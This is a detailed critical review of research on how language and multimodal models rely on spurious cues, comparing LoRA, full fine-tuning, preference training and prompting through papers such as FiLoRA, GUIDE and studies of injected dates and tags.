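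Chance accuracy also matters when judging the size of a fall. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer scientific questions about images, divides the fall by the starting accuracy. On this measure Model A loses 1 − 66/80, or 17.5%. A model that falls from 60% to 51% loses only 15%, which looks better. But if guessing scores 50%, A has kept 16 of its 30 points above chance and the other model has kept 1 of its 10. The baseline isn't always 50%. If 66% of the test films were horror, Model C could be answering "horror" every time. *BRUCE* also measures how far a model's predictions narrow to a few answers as the images get worse, which would help detect this.

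### Why training without the cue can cost accuracy

A model trained without a cue can do worse even when the cue adds no information, so the core-only score needs careful reading. Khani and Liang (2020) show this with a small example in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The cue is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number, so the core features determine the cue. The training set has one data point, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which makes s = 1 and y = 2.

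Many formulas fit one example, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the one with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares). Without the cue, the model learns y = 2z₁ and gives z₂ no weight, because z₂ was zero in training. With the cue, it can split the work and learn y = z₁ + s, where the squared weights sum to 2 instead of 4. Substituting for s gives

y = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

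Through the cue, the model gives z₂ a weight of α, while the correct weight is 2. If α is 1.5, the weight is nearly correct even though z₂ did not vary in training, and the model with the cue outperforms the core-only model. If α is −1, the weight is further from 2 than the core-only model's weight of zero, and the core-only model performs better. So a gap between the two models on ordinary test data does not prove that the cue carried extra information about the label.

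The example also shows why removing a cue at test time differs from training without it. If the experimenter sets s to zero, the model that learned y = z₁ + s predicts 1 for its own training example, while the core-only model still predicts the correct answer, 2. Training gave the cue half of the weight that z₁ should have had, and removing the cue later doesn't restore it. This could explain the 6-point gap between Model A on grey posters and the core-only model in the film task.

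Removing one cue can make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as a cue from a network that judged whether celebrities were wearing lipstick, the network became less robust to changes in whether they wore earrings. A film model trained on grey posters may likewise come to rely on the lettering, in which case it would not really be a core-only model. Khani and Liang also found that, with extra unlabelled data, a model trained without the cue roughly matched the average accuracy of the model with it. The reference therefore depends on how it is trained, so a comparison of adaptation methods needs a separate reference for each. The references for full fine-tuning and LoRA would each be trained on films with grey posters, and the prompted one would get grey posters in its examples.

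Some papers report "core accuracy", which is one point on a model's degradation curve. *Salient ImageNet* measures it by adding noise to the parts of an image that annotators marked as spurious and testing the original model again without retraining, so the result depends on the amount of noise. Core accuracy is still informative, since *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* found that some of the 42 pretrained models it examined had the same accuracy on clean images but differed widely in core accuracy. But without a model trained on core features alone to compare with, it is hard to say how much of a low score was avoidable.

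### Strength at test time and share in training

A degradation curve shows how a fixed model's accuracy changes as the experimenter alters the cue in the test inputs. An experimenter can also vary how common the cue is in the training data, train a new model each time and give all of them the same test. Both results can be plotted as accuracy falling against a percentage of "spuriousness", but the first shows how an existing film classifier would perform if poster design changed, while the second shows what kind of classifier a given collection of films will produce.

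How common a spurious cue is can mean either how often it matches the label or how many examples contain it. In Colored MNIST, every image has a colour, and the colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time. In other experiments, only some examples contain the cue, but it always matches the label when it appears. For example, if 10% of the horror films in a training set have a skull on the poster and no comedies do, a skull always indicates horror, but a model that relies on it still needs another way to classify the other 90% of horror films.

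*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the training share and compared three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also uses good and bad answers but doesn't need them in pairs. These three methods differ in what the model learns from. The study can't settle whether full fine-tuning or LoRA is more robust, because those two differ in which weights training can change.

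The team planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a broader range of questions. For example, correct answers to questions about a passage might always contain a date, or solutions to arithmetic problems always lie between 1 and 5. Most of these patterns are in the answers rather than the inputs, so they are related to the spurious cues discussed so far but not the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the 10% and 90% shares, averaged over the three model sizes.

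| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions: the "correct" answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Passage questions: answers only in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Passage questions: a date in every correct answer | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Passage questions: a keyword in every correct answer | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
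| Arithmetic: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Arithmetic: a keyword in every correct solution | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Following instructions: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

The second row has the same problem as Model C. SFT is well ahead of DPO at the 10% share and still slightly more accurate at 90%, but DPO looks far more robust because it loses only 0.4 points while SFT loses 11.9. In the first row DPO's advantage is real, because SFT ends up 17.6 points below it. The table leaves out two further instruction-following tasks, on which SFT could not degrade because it scored zero at both shares.

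Shuieh and colleagues say they emphasise the change from 10% to 90%, but they don't apply this consistently. They call DPO and KTO more robust in arithmetic, where both are more accurate than SFT. But SFT improved on both arithmetic tasks as the share of planted data rose, while KTO lost 4.9 points on one of them. SFT's gain of 10.5 points would be odd if only the planted pattern had changed, but the problems changed too. The researchers added a step to force answers into the range from 1 to 5. In one example, the model must work out that 20 baseball cards are left and then divide by 20. A higher share of planted data therefore also means more problems with an extra step.

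DPO's accuracy stays between 28.4% and 31.1% across the four passage tasks and both shares, even though the training sets are very different. This may be because training barely changed the models. SFT went through the data three times with a learning rate (the size of each update) of 0.00002, while DPO went through it once at 0.000003. The results do not include the models' accuracy before this training, so they do not show how far each method changed it. The averages also hide differences between model sizes. With KTO in the "no answer" task, the 70-billion-weight model fell from 34.1% to 31.2% and the 8-billion-weight model from 29.7% to 6.9%. The 162 trained models allow only one for each combination of size, method, data set and share, so it is unclear how much of such a gap comes from the training seed.

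Training models at only two shares measures just the total fall between them. A fuller design would train models at several shares, including zero, and draw a degradation curve for each. The curves could show, for instance, that LoRA and full fine-tuning respond alike to fading when 60% of posters match their genre but differently when 95% do. For in-context learning, the corresponding share is the proportion of worked examples in the prompt that contain the cue. An instruction-only prompt has no training share to vary, so it can be compared with the other methods only by its test-time curve.

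## The three-way comparison in the FiLoRA paper

Chung and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting, using both agreement and a degradation curve. They aimed to show that their own method, FiLoRA, is more robust than all three, and they report that it is. When they removed the spurious cues, the three baselines changed many of their answers. The baselines' accuracy fell sharply even when they weakened the cues only a little. FiLoRA changed fewer answers and lost accuracy gradually.

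The FiLoRA paper presents these results only as plots and discusses the baselines as a group, so it gives no grounds for ranking full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting against each other. FiLoRA's advantage over them may be real, but it could come from the extra training signal that FiLoRA received rather than from its design.

### The data sets and the two tests

The film task comes from Tiny MM-IMDb, a small collection of posters and plot summaries. The other two data sets, CREMA-D and RAVDESS, contain recordings of actors performing emotions, and the model has to name the emotion. CREMA-D has a diverse cast, and RAVDESS includes singing as well as speech. The core features include facial expressions, and the spurious ones include backgrounds and demographic traits.

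All four methods start from the same pretrained model, or backbone, on each data set. For the film data this is Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images and text. For the emotion data it is Qwen2.5-Omni, which also handles sound and video. Chung and colleagues tried FiLoRA on several other backbones but ran the baselines only on these two.

One test measures agreement after the spurious features are removed. The other suppresses them progressively and plots accuracy against the "suppression ratio". The appendix on robustness repeats both tests for each data set but doesn't explain how the features were removed. Removing the background of a clip could mean blurring the wall behind the actor or blacking out everything except the face, and the second edit would make the clip much less like the model's training data. It is also unclear whether a ratio of 50% means removing half of the cues or fading all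 of them by half.

### How FiLoRA works

FiLoRA, short for Focus-and-Ignore LoRA, is a version of LoRA that takes an instruction about which features to use. Ordinary LoRA adds one low-rank update to each adapted weight matrix. FiLoRA adds several, each assigned to a group of features such as narrative, appearance or demographics. It multiplies each update by a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1:

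W' = W + g₁ΔW₁ + g₂ΔW₂ + … + g_GΔW_G

Here W is the frozen matrix, G is the number of groups, and each ΔW is a LoRA update of rank 8. A small network, the instruction encoder, maps the instruction to one gate per group. If the instruction is to focus on the plot and ignore the poster's style, a well-trained encoder might set the narrative gate to 0.9 and the appearance gate to 0.1.

To learn this, the encoder needs examples in which the instruction changes the answer. A film's genre doesn't depend on the instruction, so Chung and colleagues made a second set of labels from the cues, which they call proxy labels. They used a frozen vision-language model to classify each film from features such as the poster's colours, lettering and layout, and restricted its input to make it less likely to use anything else. For the emotion clips, the cues included pitch, vocal energy and coarse visual attributes.

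Each training step then works as follows:

1. The encoder reads the instruction and sets the gates.
2. The model, with its gated updates, predicts a label.
3. The training program compares the prediction with the true label if the instruction emphasises core features, and with the proxy label if it emphasises spurious ones.
4. It adjusts the low-rank updates and the encoder to reduce the error, with a small penalty for open gates.

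When a comedy has a dark poster, its proxy label is horror, so the model learns to answer "comedy" when told to focus on the plot and "horror" when told to focus on the poster. The model learns much less about the difference from a comedy with a bright poster, because both labels are probably "comedy". The two kinds of instruction require different answers for only 32% of the films, 39% of the CREMA-D clips and 41% of the RAVDESS clips, because the proxy labels match the true ones for the rest.

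Language models wrote the 1,000 instructions for each data set after seeing real examples from it. At test time, Chung and colleagues scored every answer against the true label.

### Measuring reliance through the gates

The gates respond to instructions. On the film task, switching between "focus" and "ignore" instructions moved the gates for spurious features by an average of 0.47 and those for core features by 0.42. On the emotion tasks, the averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.41.

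A gate can move without affecting the answer, however, so Chung and colleagues also measure reliance sensitivity (RS). For an input x, an instruction I and an output y, the sensitivity to a gate g is

RS = | ∂ log p(y | x, I) / ∂g |

This is the rate at which the log-probability of the output changes as the gate opens or closes. They averaged it over the core groups and over the spurious groups:

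| Instruction | Core RS | Spurious RS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 | 1.14 |
| Ignore core features | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.45 |

These effects are modest. Closing a fully open gate could lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.50 if the sensitivity stayed at 0.184 throughout, or to about 0.56 if it stayed at 0.071. Moving several gates together could have a larger effect.

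The table shows that instructions shift the model's sensitivity from one group of updates to another, but it is weaker evidence about which features of the film the model uses. Each gate controls a matrix, and nothing guarantees that the "appearance" matrix responds only to appearance. The frozen weights also still process the whole poster when the appearance gate is shut.

RS in this form can't be measured for the baselines because they have no gates. The two plotted tests are therefore the only evidence for the claim that the baselines depend more on spurious cues than FiLoRA does.

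### Did the baselines get the same training?

FiLoRA's gates depend on the instruction, not on the film, so for any fixed instruction the gates are constants and the weighted sum of updates is a single low-rank matrix. FiLoRA is then an ordinary LoRA model whose rank is at most 8 times the number of groups. With five groups, a plain LoRA update of rank 40 could represent the same matrix.

If FiLoRA is more stable than LoRA under a given instruction, the cause must be how its update was trained or how much capacity it had. A fair comparison would give the LoRA baseline the same total rank, instructions and labels as FiLoRA. Chung and colleagues don't report the baseline's rank or say whether any of the baselines received the proxy labels.

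The comparison would have a problem whether or not the baselines trained on the proxy labels. If full fine-tuning and LoRA trained only on true labels, FiLoRA had thousands of hints about which features belong to the poster and which to the plot, and the baselines had none. If they trained on the same mixture of labels but without the instructions, some of their labels followed the poster, with nothing to indicate which ones. If half of the training examples carried proxy labels, 16% of the film labels would be wrong (half of 32%), and about 20% of the emotion labels. Since those wrong labels come from the cues, training on them would teach the baselines to rely on the cues.

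A third possibility is that the baselines received both the instructions and the proxy labels. That would be the best test of the gates, since a LoRA model can process an instruction in its input and could learn to switch between the two kinds of label without gates.

The description of the two tests doesn't specify which instruction FiLoRA received at test time. If it was told to focus on core features while the baselines saw a plain question, only FiLoRA's input indicated which features would be removed. Testing FiLoRA under its neutral instruction as well would show how much of its stability depends on that information.

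The training settings have similar gaps. Chung and colleagues say that all their experiments use a unified configuration, but it keeps the backbone frozen, whereas full fine-tuning by definition updates it. The learning rates they list are for FiLoRA's low-rank updates (0.0002) and its instruction encoder (0.0001). Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA. If they used 0.0002 for both, it could have damaged the fully fine-tuned model and made its answers unstable for reasons unrelated to cues.

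According to the FiLoRA paper, all experiments ran on a single graphics processor with 94 gigabytes of memory. Conventional mixed-precision training with AdamW, the optimiser used in the paper, takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. The full fine-tuning baseline must therefore have used a memory-saving method or updated only part of the model. The paper doesn't give these details, but they may be in the code, which is reportedly in the supplementary material.

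Chung and colleagues also fixed all their random seeds and report no measure of how results vary between seeds. The current version of the paper ends with a conference checklist that asks for error bars or significance tests. They answer "yes" on the grounds that the paper focuses on consistent trends across data sets and backbones.

FiLoRA's first place on all three data sets is some evidence of a real difference, since it would happen only once in 64 times if the four methods were equal. But a baseline with unsuitable settings would also lose consistently. The consistency across backbones applies only to FiLoRA's gates, because the baselines ran on one backbone per data set.

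FiLoRA's stability seems unlikely to come simply from changing the pretrained model less than the other methods did. With every gate at zero, FiLoRA is the frozen backbone, which the prompt-only baseline also uses. If changing the model less were enough, prompting should have been the most stable method, but Chung and colleagues report that it was unstable too.

### What disappears along with the cue

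The prompt-only baseline was never trained on the films or the clips, so its instability can't come from correlations learned there. It may come from associations in the pretraining data, or from predictions so uncertain that almost any edit could change them. A control edit would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

Another possibility is that the edit removed useful information, since the proxy labels suggest that the cues contain plenty of it. Predictions based mainly on the poster match the true genre for 68% of the films, so some loss of accuracy without the poster would be reasonable. The proxy labels match the true emotion 61% of the time for CREMA-D and 59% for RAVDESS. Random guessing would match about 17% and 13% of the time, based on the six and eight emotions in the full collections.

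These percentages may overstate how informative the cues are. A vision-language model could recognise a famous film from its poster and recall the genre, relying little on colour or lettering. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that such models don't follow restrictions perfectly, and describe the labels as leaning towards the spurious features but not purely spurious. The paper also has no core-only model to compare the baselines with.

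The FiLoRA paper offers a second, less direct piece of evidence that cues carry information about the label. It counts which groups of features each instruction involves, averages the counts for each label, and measures how much the labels' averages differ. Spurious features separated the labels almost as well as core features did. But this result describes the instructions that language models wrote about the films and clips, and it may not hold for the films and clips themselves. By one of the paper's two measures, the separation was also smaller with 10,000 instructions than with 1,000. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of instructions, but small samples tend to exaggerate such differences, so some of the original separation may have been noise.

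A more basic problem with the emotion tasks is that some of the "cues" look like core features. People often raise their voices when they are angry, so pitch and energy are reasonable evidence of emotion. The same team seems to have changed its mind about whether pitch is spurious. *GUIDE* (Han, Chung and colleagues, 2026) treats "vocal emotion" as relevant to the task and alters the pitch of CREMA-D recordings to damage it. If the FiLoRA tests removed pitch as a spurious feature, a good emotion classifier should have changed some of its answers.

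Chung and colleagues also chose RAVDESS partly because its balanced recordings minimise spurious correlations. A model trained on such data should gain little from spurious cues, so a steep fall in accuracy when they are removed is more likely to come from lost emotional information or from odd-looking clips. But their own annotations show that some mostly spurious visual features predict the emotion about as well as facial expressions do. The data may be less balanced than intended, or the annotators may have marked relevant features as spurious.

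### From the February version to GUIDE

The first version of the FiLoRA paper appeared in February 2026. The current version adds photo captioning experiments, more kinds of instruction, figures for agreement between proxy and true labels, and a section on limitations. It also makes a more cautious claim about other backbones. In February, Chung and colleagues concluded that FiLoRA's control over features was "scale-invariant" and "backbone-agnostic". In the current appendix, they say that the results support its use across different models.

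The February paper gave the spurious RS for CREMA-D under neutral instructions as 0.10 in one table and 0.11 in another. The current version uses 0.11 throughout, and this difference of 0.01 lowers the ratio of core to spurious RS from 1.40 to 1.27. The additions do not include the missing baseline settings.

GUIDE, published in the Findings of EMNLP 2026, is a successor to FiLoRA. All five of its authors also worked on FiLoRA, so it isn't an independent replication, and there doesn't appear to be one yet. GUIDE keeps FiLoRA's gated groups of low-rank updates but trains only on true labels. Its gates depend on the model's current internal state as well as the instruction, so they can change from one input to the next.

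Han and colleagues also redefine reliance sensitivity. Instead of nudging a gate, they damage one kind of evidence in the input and measure the average change in the log-probability of the answer:

RS = average of | log p(y | x, I) − log p(y | x', I) |

where x' is the damaged input. This version works for any model that reports probabilities, with or without gates. They also list the edits for each data set. For the film task, these include recolouring the poster, replacing its background, masking faces and cutting the plot summary short.

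Unlike the FiLoRA paper, GUIDE has a table of results for its baselines. The "robustness" figures below measure agreement after the edits. For photo captions, where exact matches are rare, the measure is probably similarity. The middle column gives results for a version of GUIDE with one shared LoRA update and a single gate.

| Data set | GUIDE | Single gated LoRA | Prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|
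| GQA (questions about images) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MM-IMDb (film genres) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| CREMA-D (emotions) | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| RAVDESS (emotions) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Flickr30K (photo captions) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

If these figures are right, LoRA is slightly more stable than prompting, and both are well behind GUIDE. The gap between LoRA and prompting is exactly 0.02 on all six data sets. One would expect it to vary more, because the data sets use different backbones and RAVDESS has only 491 test clips, which gives a score of 0.78 a margin of error of nearly 0.04. Han and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs that could explain this regularity, and they include no full fine-tuning baseline.

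The right-hand column may not describe prompting in the usual sense. Han and colleagues report that the gates in the "prompt-only" models moved by 0.15 to 0.19 between instructions, but a model adapted by prompting alone has no gates. Either these models kept some of GUIDE's components or the figure was calculated differently.

The gap between GUIDE and the single LoRA update may reflect a difference in trainable capacity as well as grouping. GUIDE uses four to six groups of updates at rank 8. If that rank applies to each group, as seems likely, its total rank is 32 to 48, compared with 8 for the single update. The robustness figures may also include edits to core evidence, and a model that predicts the same genre after most of the plot summary is removed isn't necessarily behaving well.

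Dropping the proxy labels removes one advantage that FiLoRA may have had over its baselines, but it also makes GUIDE's behaviour harder to explain. The correct answer is now the same under every instruction, so the training objective doesn't reward the model for closing the appearance gate when the instruction is to ignore appearance. The only other term in the objective pushes each gate towards 0 or 1 without specifying which. Han and colleagues nevertheless report that the gates follow the instructions closely, and it is unclear how training produced this behaviour.

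Larger gate movements don't correspond to larger changes in the predictions, either. On the film task, switching from a plot-focused to an appearance-focused instruction moved the gates by an average of 0.58 and changed 7.9% of the predictions. Switching from a neutral instruction to a plot-focused one moved them by only 0.28 but changed 11.6%. On all six data sets, the switch that moved the gates more changed fewer predictions.

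GUIDE's best evidence that instructions affect robustness comes from a different test, in which Han and colleagues shifted the colours of GQA images by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell fastest when the model was told to focus on appearance, and much more slowly when it was told to focus on meaning or ignore the background. All of these results came from the same trained model, so differences in rank, labels or learning rate can't explain the gap.

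## Injected cues: LoRA, full fine-tuning and in-context examples

It is debatable whether the cues in film posters and emotional voices are irrelevant, and removing them may also remove useful information. Researchers at Brown University avoid both problems by planting a cue themselves. They add a date, a country name or an HTML tag (a piece of web-page code) to training texts of one class, adapt a model to those texts, and test it with and without the cue. Sekhsaria and colleagues described the method in a 2025 preprint. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an undergraduate thesis by a co-author of the preprint, adds experiments with full fine-tuning, image models and in-context learning.

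Models learned the planted cue under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and neither method was consistently more robust to it. Higher LoRA ranks seemed to improve robustness in some conditions and reduce it in others, though much of this may be due to how well each model had learned the task. The in-context experiments found no reliance on their planted cue, but they used a different kind of model and cue from the fine-tuning experiments.

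### Planting a cue

The experiments cover four data sets: film reviews from IMDB (positive or negative), financial texts in three classes, general-knowledge questions with five answer options, and biographies of people in 28 occupations. The main language models have 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

The experimenter picks one class, such as positive reviews, and a program adds the cue to 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training texts in that class, leaving the other classes unchanged. Light injection adds one item, such as a date, to each chosen text. Heavy injection adds enough items to equal 10% of the text's tokens, so one short review in the thesis contains 14 dates.

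The program usually draws a new date for each insertion, so the model has to learn that any date signals the class rather than memorise one string. Country names come from a list of more than 190, and tags from a list of more than 100. The models still relied on the cue when the program used only one, 50 or 100 different dates.

Sekhsaria and colleagues define a spurious token as one that leaves far less uncertainty about the label than other tokens do. They measure this uncertainty with conditional entropy, which is zero if a token appears in only one class. Few tokens in the original data sets have a conditional entropy near zero. Because the definition is purely statistical, it would also cover a word like "masterpiece" if that word were predictive enough.

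### What the gap measures

After training, the researchers test each model on clean texts and on a second version of the test set, to which they have added the cue using the same settings as in training. Their main measure is

gap = accuracy with the cue present − accuracy on clean text

The paper's term for this gap, "accuracy degradation", is misleading because the gap grows when the cue helps. The dates appear in test reviews of the class they marked in training, so a model that relies on them gets more of those reviews right. Its accuracy on clean text may not have fallen. Checking this would require comparing its clean accuracy with that of a model trained without the dates.

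The gap also depends heavily on how many test texts contain the cue. IMDB's test set has 25,000 reviews, half of them positive. If half of the positive reviews get a date, that makes 6,250 dated reviews, and the other 18,750 are identical in both versions. The gap is therefore only a quarter of the change in accuracy on the dated reviews. In general,

gap = (p / K) × (a₁ − a₀)

where p is the share of the chosen class that gets the cue, K is the number of classes, and a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on the affected texts with and without it. (The researchers use balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.) The gap can't exceed p / K, and a model that already does well on clean text can't come near that limit.

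Suppose Model A gets 88% of clean reviews right in each class and 91% overall when half of the positive reviews have dates. Model B gets 70% and 73%, so both have a gap of 3 points. For Model A, dates could have corrected errors on only 3% of the test set, and they corrected all of them. For Model B, they could have corrected errors on 7.5% of the test set but corrected only 3%. Model A relies on the cue at least as much as Model B, and probably more, but the equal gaps suggest that they rely on it equally.

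The limits differ widely across the four data sets. The table compares them with the largest gaps Mateos Salles reports for LoRA under heavy injection, where half the examples in the chosen class contain the cue.

| Data set | Classes | Largest possible gap | Largest reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 25 points | 20.14 |
| Financial texts | 3 | 16.7 | 7.50 |
| General-knowledge questions | 5 | 10 | 10.04 |
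| Biographies | 28 | 1.8 | 1.06 |

The figure 10.04 appears several times in the results for general-knowledge questions and is almost certainly the limit itself. In a class of 239 questions, for example, half rounds up to 120, and 120 / 239 / 5 is 10.04%. A model with this gap got every question right with the cue and none of the same questions right without it. A gap of about 1 point on the biographies is much smaller, but it is more than half of the maximum possible there.

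### One date in each review

The insertion test described earlier avoids these limits because Sekhsaria and colleagues added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, regardless of class. The table gives the full counts, with a model trained without dates for comparison.

| Training data | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted cue (the "base model") | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| A date in every class 0 review | 24,686 | 314 |
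| A date in every class 1 review | 512 | 24,488 |

Each class has 12,500 reviews, so the model in the second row must have put at least 12,186 class 1 reviews into class 0. Its cue-following rate is therefore at least 97.5% with a single date as the cue, and by the same reasoning the rate in the third row is at least 95.9%.

However, this cue was unusually easy to exploit, since a model could classify every training review correctly just by checking for a date. Most of the other text experiments put the cue in only half of the chosen class, so checking for a date classifies only 75% of the reviews correctly, and the model has to read the text to get the rest right.

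Mateos Salles also looks for signs of the shortcut in the models' attention, which determines how much each token contributes to the output. Attention has low entropy when it concentrates on a few tokens. Mateos Salles reports lower entropy in the class with dates, and suggests treating a difference of more than 5% as a warning sign. In one example, the entropy is 6.63 bits for a review with a single date and 7.58 bits for a review without dates.

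These are different reviews, though, and the undated one is more than 1.5 times as long. If attention were spread evenly, the extra length alone would add about 0.6 bits of entropy. The first review also has higher entropy with 14 dates (6.90) than with one. Comparing the same review with and without a date would give much clearer evidence.

### How rank changes the gap

The next table shows gaps in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter Snowflake Arctic model trained on IMDB, with the cue injected into half the examples of one class.

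| Injection | Cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Date | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Heavy | Country | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Heavy | HTML tag | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Light | Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Light | Country | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Light | HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |

Under heavy injection, the gap shrinks as the rank rises. Under light injection, the gap grows with rank for countries and tags but shrinks slightly for dates. The position of the cue hardly matters, since at a given rank and injection strength, dates at the beginning, at the end and at random places give gaps within about 0.2 points of each other.

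Mateos Salles concludes that a higher rank makes models more robust to heavy injection and less robust to light injection. But the gap depends on how well a model has learned the cue and on how many mistakes it makes without the cue, and rank could affect either.

Under heavy injection, even a rank-1 model probably learns the cue well, because the cue appears many times in each affected text. The size of the gap then depends mainly on clean accuracy. Multiplying the gap by four gives the effect on the dated reviews alone. At rank 1, dates raise accuracy on those reviews by 46 points, so the model got at most 54% of them right without the dates. At rank 64, the rise is 16 points. The higher-rank model may be better at classifying reviews from the rest of their text, yet rely no less on dates when they are present.

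Light injection gives the model less to learn from. Country names can occur in ordinary film reviews, and many IMDB reviews already contain line-break tags, so a rank-1 model may barely pick up the weak signal from one more country or tag. A string like 2078-07-19 is much more distinctive. If even the rank-1 model learns it, that would explain why the gap for dates starts at 4.21 and doesn't grow.

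Plots for a smaller model from the same family, with 22 million weights, support part of this explanation. Under light injection, its accuracy with the cue rose with rank, while its clean accuracy stayed roughly level. Higher-rank models used the cue more, as the thesis says, but this doesn't seem to have made them worse at classifying clean reviews.

Under heavy injection, the gap is smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the thesis's 21 combinations of model and data set, and larger in the other seven. It is smaller for all six models on IMDB, but for only one of the four tested on biographies.

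In some of the exceptions, the gap is exactly zero at rank 1. For the 22-million-weight model, it rises to 5.89 on the financial texts and 0.85 on the biographies at rank 64. At rank 1, this model may have learned neither the task nor the cue and given the same answer to every input. Sekhsaria and colleagues say exceptions usually occur when a model does poorly on the task, and that longer training often restores the pattern.

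### Training length and model size

The effect of rank fades when training lasts longer. These are the gaps for the 22-million-weight model on IMDB under heavy injection.

| LoRA rank | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.14 | 6.95 | 5.27 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 5.07 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 7.71 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 64 | 6.97 | 4.26 | 4.34 |

After 500 steps, the rank-1 model's gap is 13 points larger than the rank-64 model's, but after 30,000 steps the difference is less than 1 point. So low rank seems mainly to have slowed the model in learning to read reviews, and most of the apparent vulnerability disappeared once it caught up. According to the thesis, all the models trained until convergence, but the rank-1 model clearly hadn't converged after 500 steps, the standard training length for models with fewer than a billion weights.

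Mateos Salles emphasises that longer training didn't remove the gap. A gap of 4.34 points still means that dates raise accuracy on the affected reviews by about 17 points. The gap had almost stopped shrinking at the higher ranks, so training for even longer would probably not have helped much.

Larger models generally have smaller gaps on IMDB. Under heavy injection at rank 64, the gap is 6.97 points for the model with 22 million weights, 1.19 and 1.10 for two models with 3 billion weights, and 0.85 for Llama-3-8B. But when a model rarely makes mistakes, there are few for the cue to correct. If Llama-3-8B gets 96% of clean positive reviews right, its gap can't exceed 1 point even if it always follows the dates. Adding dates to negative reviews would show whether it always follows them.

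The evidence given that model size offers no protection is a gap of 12.26 points for Mistral-Small-24B (24 billion weights) after 7,500 steps. Dates would then have raised accuracy on the affected reviews by 49 points, so the model would have got at most 51% of them right without dates. That is surprisingly poor for such a large model on a simple task. It could reflect severe reliance on the cue or a training run that went wrong, and one figure isn't enough to tell which.

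### A theory of why rank matters both ways

Mateos Salles offers a theory to explain the two effects of rank, and says it is not a formal proof. It treats the pretrained model as a fixed function φ that turns a text x into a vector. Adding the cue shifts the vector:

φ(x with the cue) = φ(x) + αψ

Here ψ is the direction of the shift and α is its strength. Training can make use of ψ or of another direction, u, which stands for the meaning of the text. A rank-r update can work only within an r-dimensional part of the space. If P_r v is the portion of a direction v that lies in that part, then its length,

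a_v(r) = ‖P_r v‖

measures how well the update can represent v.

A date shifts every text in roughly the same way, so one dimension is enough to represent it, and a_ψ hardly changes with rank. Meaning is more varied and needs many dimensions, so a_u keeps growing as rank increases. Under heavy injection, the model quickly learns all it can from the dates. The remaining errors come from texts whose labels the dates don't predict, and a higher rank makes it easier to learn what those texts mean. Under light injection, according to the theory, the dates alone bring the training error close to its minimum, so extra dimensions add little except a cleaner version of the shortcut.

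The thesis also compares how strongly training pulls the update towards meaning and towards the cue. If p is the share of training texts with the cue, the ratio is approximately

a_u(r) / (αp × a_ψ(1))

This ratio rises with rank for any α and p, so alone it implies that higher ranks also help under light injection. The theory's opposite result depends on the assumption that a model can do well in training using lightly injected dates alone. That might hold if every text in the class had a date. But in the experiments that inject dates into half of the class, the other half has none, so a rule based on dates alone misclassifies a quarter of the reviews at either injection strength.

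A more basic problem is that rank doesn't limit anything in the theory's classifier. In the theory, the change to the weights for each class is U_y v_y, where U_y is a matrix with d rows and r columns and v_y has r entries. LoRA trains both factors, so even at rank 1, where U_y is a single column of d numbers, the product can be any vector of length d. A low rank does restrict the large matrices inside a real network, but the theory leaves these out. The theory may still be right that a simple cue needs fewer directions than the meaning of a text.

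### Full fine-tuning and DoRA

Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, so if a higher rank protects against heavy injection, full fine-tuning should do at least as well as LoRA at rank 64, though a few directions might still dominate its updates in practice. The thesis tests full fine-tuning on IMDB with five models. The table compares the full fine-tuning gaps with the LoRA gaps under heavy injection.

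| Model | Weights | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM-270M | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
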